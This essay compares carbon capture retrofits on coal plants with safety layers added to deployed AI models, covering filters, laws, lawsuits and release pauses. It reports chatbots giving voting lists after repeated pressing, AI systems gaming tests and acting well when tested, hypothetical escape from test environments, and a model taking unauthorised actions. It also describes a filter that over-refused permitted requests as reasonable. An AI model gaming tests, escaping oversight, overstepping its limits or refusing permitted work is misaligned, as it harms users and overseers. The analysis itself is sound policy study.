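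Some additions were also silent, such as Fable 5's downgrading of requests about AI development, which Anthropic made visible within days of the launch. Paying customers notice when a product gets worse and have reason to investigate. They have much less reason to check whether a filter has stopped blocking things, so the lack of documented removals is poor evidence that removals are rare.

Public criticism doesn't always bring a change. Anthropic found that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The government's order covered only Anthropic's two models. If Anthropic's tests were sound, several companies' models shared a weakness that led to a widely publicised retrofit at one of those companies.

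McQue (2026) gives another example in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, a story for NPR, the American public radio network, on how five chatbots handled requests for voting advice. All five declined at first. Four of them produced lists of candidates after the reporter claimed to be in a hurry and pressed two or three times, according to *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the story. One of the four was Grok, whose owner, SpaceX, didn't respond to NPR and had published no policy for the midterms.

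That test was small, with three invented voters in one state, and a company could have made changes later without announcing them. Still, one of the companies involved announced no fix after the failure was publicised.

### A safeguard in one place and not another

The same NPR story covered a larger study by the consultancy Dewey Square Group for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 13.9% of the answers that seven chatbots gave about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. In 5.9% of answers, the errors could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude did worst, with about a third of its answers wrong or outdated.

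Anthropic replied that the researchers had done part of the work through its API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had compared answers from the API and the website and found them similar. Both could be right if the missing safeguards do little for questions about deadlines. Whatever caused the errors, Anthropic's reply implies that people using the same model through different products may not get the same protection.

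Claude's new instructions on voting advice have a similar limit. Anthropic added them to Claude.ai, its consumer app, but companies that build their own products through the API write their own instructions, so the change doesn't automatically reach their users.

The number of people affected by a gap in safety measures can change quickly. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.51% of American conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting. On Election Day the share was above 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). A gap that affected few people in September could have affected ten times as many on Election Day, when errors were hardest to correct.

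Coverage can also depend on who and where the user is:

- **Location:** xAI blocks the generation of images of real people in underwear and similar clothing only in places where they are illegal, according to DW.
- **Age:** Character.AI's limit works only if the company can tell who is under 18. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about how it would check.
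- **Consent:** ChatGPT's parental controls start only after both the parent and the teenager accept an invitation, as NTD's *OpenAI Adds Parental Controls to ChatGPT Following Teen Suicide Lawsuit* explains. A teenager who wants to avoid them can decline.
- **Product:** GPT-4o left ChatGPT in February 2026 but stayed available through the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

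A table with one row for each measure doesn't show these differences. For example, ChatGPT has parental controls, but the share of teenage users whose accounts have them switched on could be anywhere from tiny to substantial.

### Why the cases give no rate

No count exists of deployed models or of those that received a safety retrofit, so uptake can't be calculated. The nine cases are ones that made the news or that a company chose to describe, so they can show that retrofits happen and what prompted some of them, but not how common they are.

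Developers have almost certainly made many more than nine retrofits. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year in ChatGPT, and only one caused a public controversy. Each update could have made the model slightly more or less safe. Developers also adjust classifiers as they learn about new attacks, and they have good reason not to publish every change, since a detailed description could help an attacker.

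Models are just as hard to count. OpenAI retired ten models from ChatGPT between 13 February and 11 March 2026, counting the "Instant", "Thinking" and "Pro" versions separately. Parental controls apply to a person's account, whichever model is answering, so they could count as one retrofit or as one per model.

The cases are also unrepresentative. All of them come from large companies with well-known consumer products, which attract reporters, lawyers and regulators. A small company with a few thousand business customers could run a model without any filter for years and get no press coverage.

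Every case also involves a service that the developer controls. Meta's new rules for teenagers, for instance, covered the chatbots in its own apps but not other people's copies of its open-weight Llama models. True uptake, including every copy of every open-weight model, could be very low even if all the big hosted services had excellent safeguards.

### Holding back the release

A developer can avoid some retrofits by delaying release until the safeguards are ready. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the company had recently and voluntarily paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a passage describing the existing classifiers as "not yet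 at the standard" that more capable models need. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

In the same essay, Amodei announced a separate delay, which postponed pretraining of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical staff to safety-related projects and that its current models stay available. Unlike the release pause, which holds back finished models, this delay affects a model that doesn't exist yet. Neither takes anything away from current users or adds a safeguard to the models they are using.

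Anthropic had made the opposite choice in June, when it launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter instead of waiting for a better one. People got a powerful model sooner but had to put up with its filter's errors. This was reasonable as long as the filter erred towards blocking too much. Releasing first and improving later is much harder to defend if a filter lets dangerous requests through.

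Developers have also used partial releases. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, to a small group of companies, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. In August OpenAI introduced new safety practices after finding that its forthcoming Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By September both companies were giving some models to selected partners first and slowing or pausing other releases, but neither was stopping, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

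Delaying release protects everyone from a new model's weaknesses, and it is the only approach that works equally well for hosted and open-weight models. It costs the developer revenue and may let a competitor get ahead, but these losses are hard to measure from outside the company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, but share prices move for many reasons, and investors may have expected the delay to be short.

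A company can also end a voluntary pause whenever it wants. In the essay's account, release depends on better classifiers, but the company decides when they are good enough. A model that is never released to the public doesn't need a retrofit, so a low number of retrofits could partly reflect caution before release.

### What the law requires of older models

Some AI laws apply to a model when it goes on sale, and others apply to a service for as long as it runs. Laws that apply at the time of sale often exempt older models, much as American law exempted old power plants from sulphur limits.

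The EU's AI Act covers both new general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and models already on the market. Since 2 August 2025, developers of new models have had to document them and, for the most capable ones, assess and reduce serious risks. If a model was on the market before 2 August 2025, Article 111 gives its developer until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Two years is about as long as a leading model stays in service, so developers will have retired many of the exempt models before the deadline. GPT-5 isn't exempt because OpenAI launched it five days after the cut-off, but GPT-4o was exempt, and OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT 18 months before its deadline. Under the European Commission's guidelines, developers also don't have to retrain exempt models, or make them unlearn material, where that is impossible. This is sensible because unlearning works poorly, but it leaves filters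 and monitoring as the main ways to make an old model safer.

The exemption for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, is broader. The Act applies to older high-risk systems only if their designs change significantly after the cut-off date, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. The cut-off was originally August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and member states agreed to postpone the rules for most of these systems to December 2027, which gives companies longer to release products that qualify for the exemption. The exemption could also discourage companies from making major safety improvements, because a significant design change ends it, though adding a filter might not count as one.

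The Act's bans, for example on AI that manipulates people in seriously harmful ways, have no such exemption. They have applied to both old and new systems since February 2025.

California and New York have passed laws of both kinds:

| Law | Main requirements | Models already in use |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, from January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents; they also publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model | The framework and incident rules can cover them; the model report isn't due unless they change substantially |
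| California SB 243, from January 2026 | Companion chatbots need a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and extra protections for children | Covered |
| New York's AI companion law, from November 2025 | A similar procedure for suicidal users, and regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human | Covered |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety frameworks and incident reports, similar to California SB 53 | Covered in part |

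The companion chatbot laws come closest to requiring a retrofit. They regulate the service, so an operator can't avoid them by arguing that its model is old. SB 243 also lets an injured user sue for at least $1,000 per violation. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. A developer has to explain how it manages catastrophic risks, but it doesn't have to install a particular filter on any model, new or old.

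The Fable 5 order relied on export controls instead of an AI safety law. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this an escalation in the use of such controls. The case showed that a government can already take a hosted model out of service within a day, although the order restricted who could use the models and didn't specify a safeguard.

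Congress hasn't passed any of the main bills on frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that would each create a federal regulator with power to block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model is released, but this would not by itself affect a model that millions of people already use. Another, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, which could give them a reason to keep improving a model after launch.

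### Lawsuits over models already in use

Ordinary liability law has no general exemption for older models. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

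The protections that OpenAI added in 2025 could help its defence by showing that it responded. They could also help the states argue that such measures were feasible and that OpenAI should have introduced them sooner. A company that could face the states' argument has a reason to add safeguards before anyone is harmed, but it may hesitate to announce a fix that looks like an admission.

Amodei wants new federal rules to leave this liability intact, so that companies pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with an AI law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but doubts that liability alone is enough, because the incentives are misaligned. The cases so far partly support his doubt. Lawsuits preceded important changes at OpenAI and Character.AI, but in both cases the families sued only after a child had been harmed.

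## Does the carbon capture record predict how often AI developers will retrofit safety?

The carbon capture record is a poor guide to how often AI developers will add cheap filters to hosted chatbots, because these filters involve almost none of the expense that put off most coal plant owners. It is a better guide to how often they will add safety layers that are costly or that mainly protect people who aren't customers, and to whether they will keep a filter running after they install it.

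Nobody seems to have published a comparison between carbon capture retrofits and safety layers added to AI models. Hudson (2025), in *The ominous parallels*, likens AI itself to carbon capture, as a technology that promoters have repeatedly oversold, but doesn't discuss safety measures. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* covers catastrophic risk, local opposition to data centres, job losses and how to share the profits. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate advocate, is mostly about how movements win support. None of them mentions capture retrofits, so any argument must combine separate evidence about power plants and AI.

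### The argument step by step

In its simplest form, the argument runs:

1. Owners add a measure to a working plant or model only when it pays them to.
2. Carbon capture rarely paid, because owners bore the cost, other people got most of the benefit, and no law forced owners to act.
3. Safety layers on deployed AI models are in the same position.
4. Developers will therefore rarely add them.

Private companies generally retrofit only when it is profitable, but state-owned companies can accept a loss for political reasons. Governments own four of the five coal units with large-scale capture, and Petra Nova is the only private one. Most leading AI developers are private, which by itself suggests they will retrofit less often. But private developers will sometimes risk losing business too, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5 with a filter broad enough to annoy paying customers.

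Good evidence supports the explanation of why capture failed. In the American sample that Abdulla and colleagues studied, developers abandoned 13 of the 14 most expensive projects, and the fourteenth was Kemper, which dropped capture. Of the 15 successful industrial projects, 11 had arranged to sell their carbon dioxide for oil production. Developers cancelled or withdrew close to 90% of the capture capacity proposed for power plants. CATF and NRDC (2025) object that cancellations are common in all kinds of infrastructure, but in the data they cite on nearly 38,000 American electricity transmission projects, developers cancelled or withdrew only a little over 15%.

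The weakest step is the claim that AI safety layers are in the same position as carbon capture retrofits. Both cost the owner money and help other people, but so does a smoke alarm in a rented flat. The comparison depends on how large those costs and benefits are.

### When does a retrofit pay?

An owner who cares only about money should retrofit when:

R + A > K + C + L

All five terms are yearly amounts:

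- R is the revenue or subsidy that the measure brings in.
- A is the expected fines, damages and lost custom that it avoids.
- K is the up-front cost, spread over the years of use.
- C is the running cost.
- L is the value of lost output, such as unsold electricity or wrongly refused requests.

The coal column below uses NETL's 650 MW model plant with the 12-year tax credit, in 2023 prices. The chatbot columns use the earlier example of a service with $200 million in yearly revenue. The cheap classifier increases computing by 1% and the costly layer by 25%, and each needs ten specialists, who together cost $4 million. The open-weight column covers a developer who retrains a released model and publishes a safer version.

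| $ million a year | Coal plant | Chatbot, cheap classifier | Chatbot, costly layer | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue or subsidy (R) | 301 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Losses avoided (A) | About 0 | Unknown | Unknown | Probably small |
| Up-front cost (K) | 132 | Included in staff | Included in staff | 1 |
| Running cost (C) | 87 | 5 | 29 | 0 |
| Lost output (L) | 51 | 0.1–1.2 | 0.8–9.1 | 0 |
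| Total cost | 270 | 5–6 | 30–38 | 1 |
| Measured or set by law | Credit per tonne | Extra computing, wrong refusals | Extra computing, wrong refusals | Nothing |
| Modelled or assumed | Equipment cost, running hours, storage price | Size of service, staff, revenue lost per refusal | Size of service, staff, revenue lost per refusal | Everything |

On these figures, the coal plant makes about $31 million a year from capture if it runs at 85% of its maximum output. At 40%, it earns about $142 million from the credit and spends about $200 million on capture. It breaks even near 70%. CATF and NRDC point out that EPA's modelling for the 2024 rule showed coal plants with capture running above 80%. Whether capture pays therefore depends on a forecast of how much the plant will run, which nobody has tested on an American coal plant under the current credit.

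Even in the favourable case, a one-in-ten chance of losing the credit would be enough to eliminate the profit. Building at Petra Nova's actual cost per megawatt would also be enough, because it would raise the yearly payment on the equipment from $132 million to about $235 million.

Since the repeal of the 2024 rule, an American coal plant faces no federal penalty for failing to capture its emissions, so its owner avoids almost no losses by retrofitting. One benefit of the repeal, according to EPA (2026), is that the public will no longer have to fund billions of dollars in carbon storage tax credits. That saving exists only if owners capture less without the rule, so the agency evidently didn't expect the credit alone to persuade all of them to retrofit.

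Whether either safety layer would pay for itself on the chatbot depends on losses that nobody has measured. The cheap classifier would have to keep about 3% of customers from leaving, and the costly layer 15–19%. Alternatively, if a serious incident would cost the company $100 million in damages and lost business, has a 15% chance of happening each year, and either layer would halve that chance, the protection is worth $7.5 million a year. That covers the cost of the cheap classifier but only a quarter of the cost of the other layer. If the annual chance of an incident were 5%, neither layer would pay for itself.

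The open-weight developer's costs are low, but it would probably gain little. People who want harmful answers can keep using the old version, and nobody pays the developer for the new one. *Deployment corrections* (2023), which proposes ways for developers to restrict or fix models after release, excludes open-source models because such restrictions are "largely unenforceable". A company that hosts its own copy instead weighs the same costs and gains as in the chatbot case.

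### Comparing the conditions

The inequality leaves out some things that affect whether a retrofit happens and lasts. The table compares an American coal plant with a hosted model.

| Condition | Existing coal plant | Hosted AI model | Effect on expected uptake in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost share | Capture adds about 135% to the cost of power | About 3% of revenue for a cheap layer, 15–19% for a costly one | Raises it, especially for cheap layers |
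| Who gains | Almost entirely other people | Customers, for some harms; strangers, for others | Raises it for harms to customers |
| Legal duty | No federal duty to capture | Some duties, and lawsuits | Raises it |
| Cheaper substitutes | A gas plant without capture | The next model, or withdrawing a feature | Lowers it, mainly for costly layers |
| Remaining life | Often 10–30 years | About 2 years | Lowers it if the up-front cost is high |
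| Reversibility | Most of the money is spent for good | Often a change of settings | Raises installation, lowers the share kept running |
| Ease of checking | Large equipment and measurable emissions | Hidden on company servers | Lowers it |

Cost is the biggest difference. EPA has usually judged pollution controls by the cost of each ton removed and by the increase in the cost of each megawatt-hour. The chatbot's equivalent of the cost per megawatt-hour is the cost per request, which is easy to calculate. Spread over 10 billion requests, $6 million is 0.06 cents per request. The equivalent of the cost per ton is the cost per harm prevented, which no developer can calculate without knowing how many harms a filter has prevented. Developers therefore know much more about a layer's cost than about its effect, and are likely to prefer cheap layers to effective ones.

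Harm from a chatbot is also easier to trace to a particular company than harm from a power plant's carbon emissions. When EPA proposed scrapping its remaining carbon limits, it called the possible health harms from American power plants' emissions too "uncertain, conjectural, remote, and convoluted" to regulate. That reasoning is open to dispute, but nobody can trace a flood to one power plant. The parents who sued OpenAI, by contrast, could name a victim, a product and a series of conversations.

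That advantage disappears for the worst harms, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $1 billion has a model with a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, so a $6 million filter that removes the risk is well worth its cost to society. But the company's own expected loss is only $100,000 a year. Like carbon capture, a layer against catastrophic misuse can therefore cost its owner more than it saves them, even if it is cheap. Liability alone wouldn't lead the developer to add the filter, though its own convictions, regulation or fear of a government order might.

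Legal duties for existing AI systems are patchy but growing. Article 111 of the EU AI Act now includes an unusually clear retrofit requirement. If a system that generates synthetic text, images, audio or video was on the market before August 2026, the company behind it had a four-month grace period, until 2 December 2026, to add the machine-readable marks required by Article 50(2). For general-purpose models, the EU's AI Office gained the power to issue penalties on 2 August 2026, according to Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Tracker*. Older models have a later deadline, in August 2027, which also covers modified versions if both they and the originals were on the market before August 2025, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*.

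*Notes from the other existential risk* points out that climate change has billions of emitters, while AI has only a handful of leading developers. This should make rules for hosted models easier to enforce. It doesn't help much with open-weight models, which thousands of companies and individuals can run.

Hart and Kallas note that a utility can lose its investment in pollution controls if the rules change after it has paid for them, so caution is often reasonable. A developer who installs a classifier to satisfy a rule can switch it off after a repeal and lose little. Installing a classifier is therefore less risky, but an announced classifier is weaker evidence of lasting protection than a scrubber with a monitor on the chimney.

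Cost and law should probably count for more than the other conditions, since they best explain what happened with scrubbers and carbon capture. If so, cheap safety layers should become common on large hosted services, and expensive ones should remain rare without legal pressure. Most conditions are less favorable for open-weight models, so the share of all model copies with added safety layers could be as low as the share of power plants with carbon capture.

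### Is there a better comparison?

Four coal retrofits, or five if Longdong counts, are a small basis for a general rule. The thousands of owners who decided against capture are evidence too, but their decisions weren't independent, because most faced similar technology, cheap gas and the same lack of binding rules. Abdulla and colleagues suggest using their method for other young technologies, such as advanced nuclear power and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, but warn that researchers would need to adjust it even to study carbon capture in other countries. Applying their findings to software extends them much further, so the carbon capture record is more useful for deciding what to look for in AI than for estimating how often developers will retrofit safety.

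When Kazlou and colleagues forecast the growth of carbon capture, they chose nuclear power as a close comparison because it too is expensive, complex and built in large units. They assumed growth as fast as that of sulphur scrubbers only in their most optimistic case, which they called "less realistic". Judged by cost, complexity and unit size, a classifier has little in common with a capture unit. Kazlou and colleagues also found that new technologies typically take off after reaching between 0.1% and 2.5% of their final market. Capture on existing coal plants is still at about 0.03%, so its record may be better evidence about young technologies than about retrofits.

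Scrubbers can be a misleading precedent for AI, although they may seem a better comparison than carbon capture because companies eventually added them to most old American coal capacity. They do show that uptake can rise quickly after a long delay. Brown reports in *From FGD to CCS* that Ed Davey, then Britain's energy secretary, cited them as a precedent when he launched a new phase of the government's carbon capture plans. Britain still has no large power station with capture in operation. Scrubbers and carbon capture look similar from the outside, but their costs and legal histories were very different.

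Software patches are a closer match than carbon capture for inexpensive safety layers on hosted models. Technology companies routinely fix products already in use, often without waiting for a law, because the fix costs little and customers expect it. An open-weight model is more like software that users have to update themselves, except that some users want the flaw. The comparison is weaker for safety layers that make a product slower or make it refuse more requests. A patch that did that would meet much more resistance, and in this respect such layers are closer to carbon capture.

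Another difference is that people adapt their attacks to get past AI safeguards, while carbon capture equipment faces no such opponent. Developers may therefore retrofit often without making their models any safer overall, because each retrofit only restores protection that attackers have defeated. The number of retrofits is an even worse measure of AI safety than the number of scrubbers was of pollution control in China. It would be better to test how often current attacks succeed.

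### Harm before the fix

Retrofits usually come after something has gone wrong. In the nine AI cases, the changes came between four days and about a year after the event that prompted them. A year's delay in fitting a capture unit adds a year of emissions to a problem that has built up over more than a century. But if a model helped someone release a dangerous virus, most of the damage could happen before anyone added a filter.

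*Notes from the other existential risk* gives reason to doubt that even a bad event would lead developers to act afterwards. It argues that storms, floods and heatwaves haven't produced changes in proportion to the climate problem, because attention fades unless a movement keeps up the pressure. The AI cases are slightly more encouraging, since most of the companies changed something within weeks. But the changes were narrow, and the same weakness sometimes remained in other companies' models.

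Korzekwa (2023) raises a deeper objection in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, written for the research group AI Impacts. He describes a common approach in which a company builds an AI system, tests it, and then either fixes it or releases it. This approach assumes that most harm happens after release and that tests on the finished system can show whether it is safe. Korzekwa thinks both assumptions fail for advanced AI.

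He gives several examples of systems that passed tests for the wrong reasons. A simulated robot meant to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which only made it look as if it was grasping the object. In another experiment, a researcher tested simulated organisms separately to remove any that reproduced faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing during it. A capable AI system with harmful goals would have a similar incentive to behave well during tests. If it did, a developer might see no reason to retrofit the model, or might add a safety layer that passes its tests but fails in use.

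He also argues that an AI system could cause serious harm during development, for instance by manipulating staff or exploiting a security flaw to escape its test environment. This risk was largely hypothetical when he wrote, but by September 2026 Anthropic had paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions.

If Korzekwa is right, uptake shouldn't be the main worry, because even universal retrofitting would leave the most serious risks in place. The carbon capture record can't show whether he is right, since a power station emits nothing before it runs and doesn't behave differently when an inspector is watching. But his argument is about highly capable systems and applies less to ordinary misuse. For example, a company can measure fairly well how often a chatbot gives teenagers advice on self-harm, and reduce it after release. Korzekwa accepts that rules like those for product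 safety may be useful alongside others, especially early on.

Building safety in can't entirely replace retrofits either. *Deployment corrections* recommends that developers prepare to restrict or fix deployed models, partly because some dangers appear only when someone improves a model's performance after release. A model might be safe enough as a chatbot but become dangerous once it can use new tools, and no check before release could fully cover that.

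### Predictions that could prove false

The comparison is useful only if it leads to predictions that could turn out wrong. The thresholds below are rough judgements, but they are specific enough to test.

If a safety layer adds less than 5% to a model's computing and a leading developer has shown that it works, most other large hosted services will probably add something similar within a year. If it adds more than 20%, few are likely to do so without a law, a lawsuit or a government order. Widespread voluntary adoption of layers above 20% would be evidence against the comparison with carbon capture. If layers below 5% stayed rare, that would suggest that the amount of added computing matters less than it seems to.

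The EU's rule on marking AI-generated material is an early test of whether regulation affects when developers retrofit. If it does, a survey in mid-2027 should find that companies that weren't already marking this material started in the months around 2 December 2026, much as American utilities added scrubbers around the deadlines of a new rule. If the survey instead finds that most large services still don't mark their output, or that most had been marking it long before the rule, the deadline mattered less than we would expect from the scrubber record.

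The August 2027 deadline for older general-purpose models should lead developers to withdraw more models than they retrofit. When American coal plant owners faced new limits in 2012, they planned to close more capacity than they planned to equip to meet the limits, and AI developers can replace a model far more easily than those owners could replace a plant. This prediction will be wrong if developers bring more of the exempt hosted models up to the new standard than they withdraw.

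Some filters that companies have announced won't be running everywhere. If an auditor inspected a year of records from 20 hosted services whose operators say they use a particular filter, the auditor should find that at four or more of them the filter was off for at least a month for some group of users or some way of reaching the model. Such gaps should be much rarer at services that continuously send records to an outside body, since China's scrubbers ran far more reliably after the government required live monitoring. If the auditor found no more than one such gap among the 20 services, the comparison with idle scrubbers would be wrong. The auditor should count outdated filters separately.

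If AI developers follow the carbon capture record, they will leave most promises to add safety later unfulfilled when there is no deadline, penalty or commercial benefit. None of the British power stations built with space for carbon capture has added it. AI developers have kept some promises, including OpenAI's parental controls and Anthropic's better biology filter for Fable 5, but OpenAI was facing a lawsuit and Anthropic had customers to win back. A test of this prediction should therefore cover promises made without such pressure. If developers keep more than half of them within a year, the British experience is a poor guide.

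Finally, safer versions of open-weight models will probably displace the old ones slowly. A year after a developer publishes a version with stronger safeguards, people will probably still be downloading the original at more than a tenth of the new version's rate, if both are available and equally capable. Download counts don't include copies people already have, so even a quick shift in downloads would show only that new users prefer the new version.
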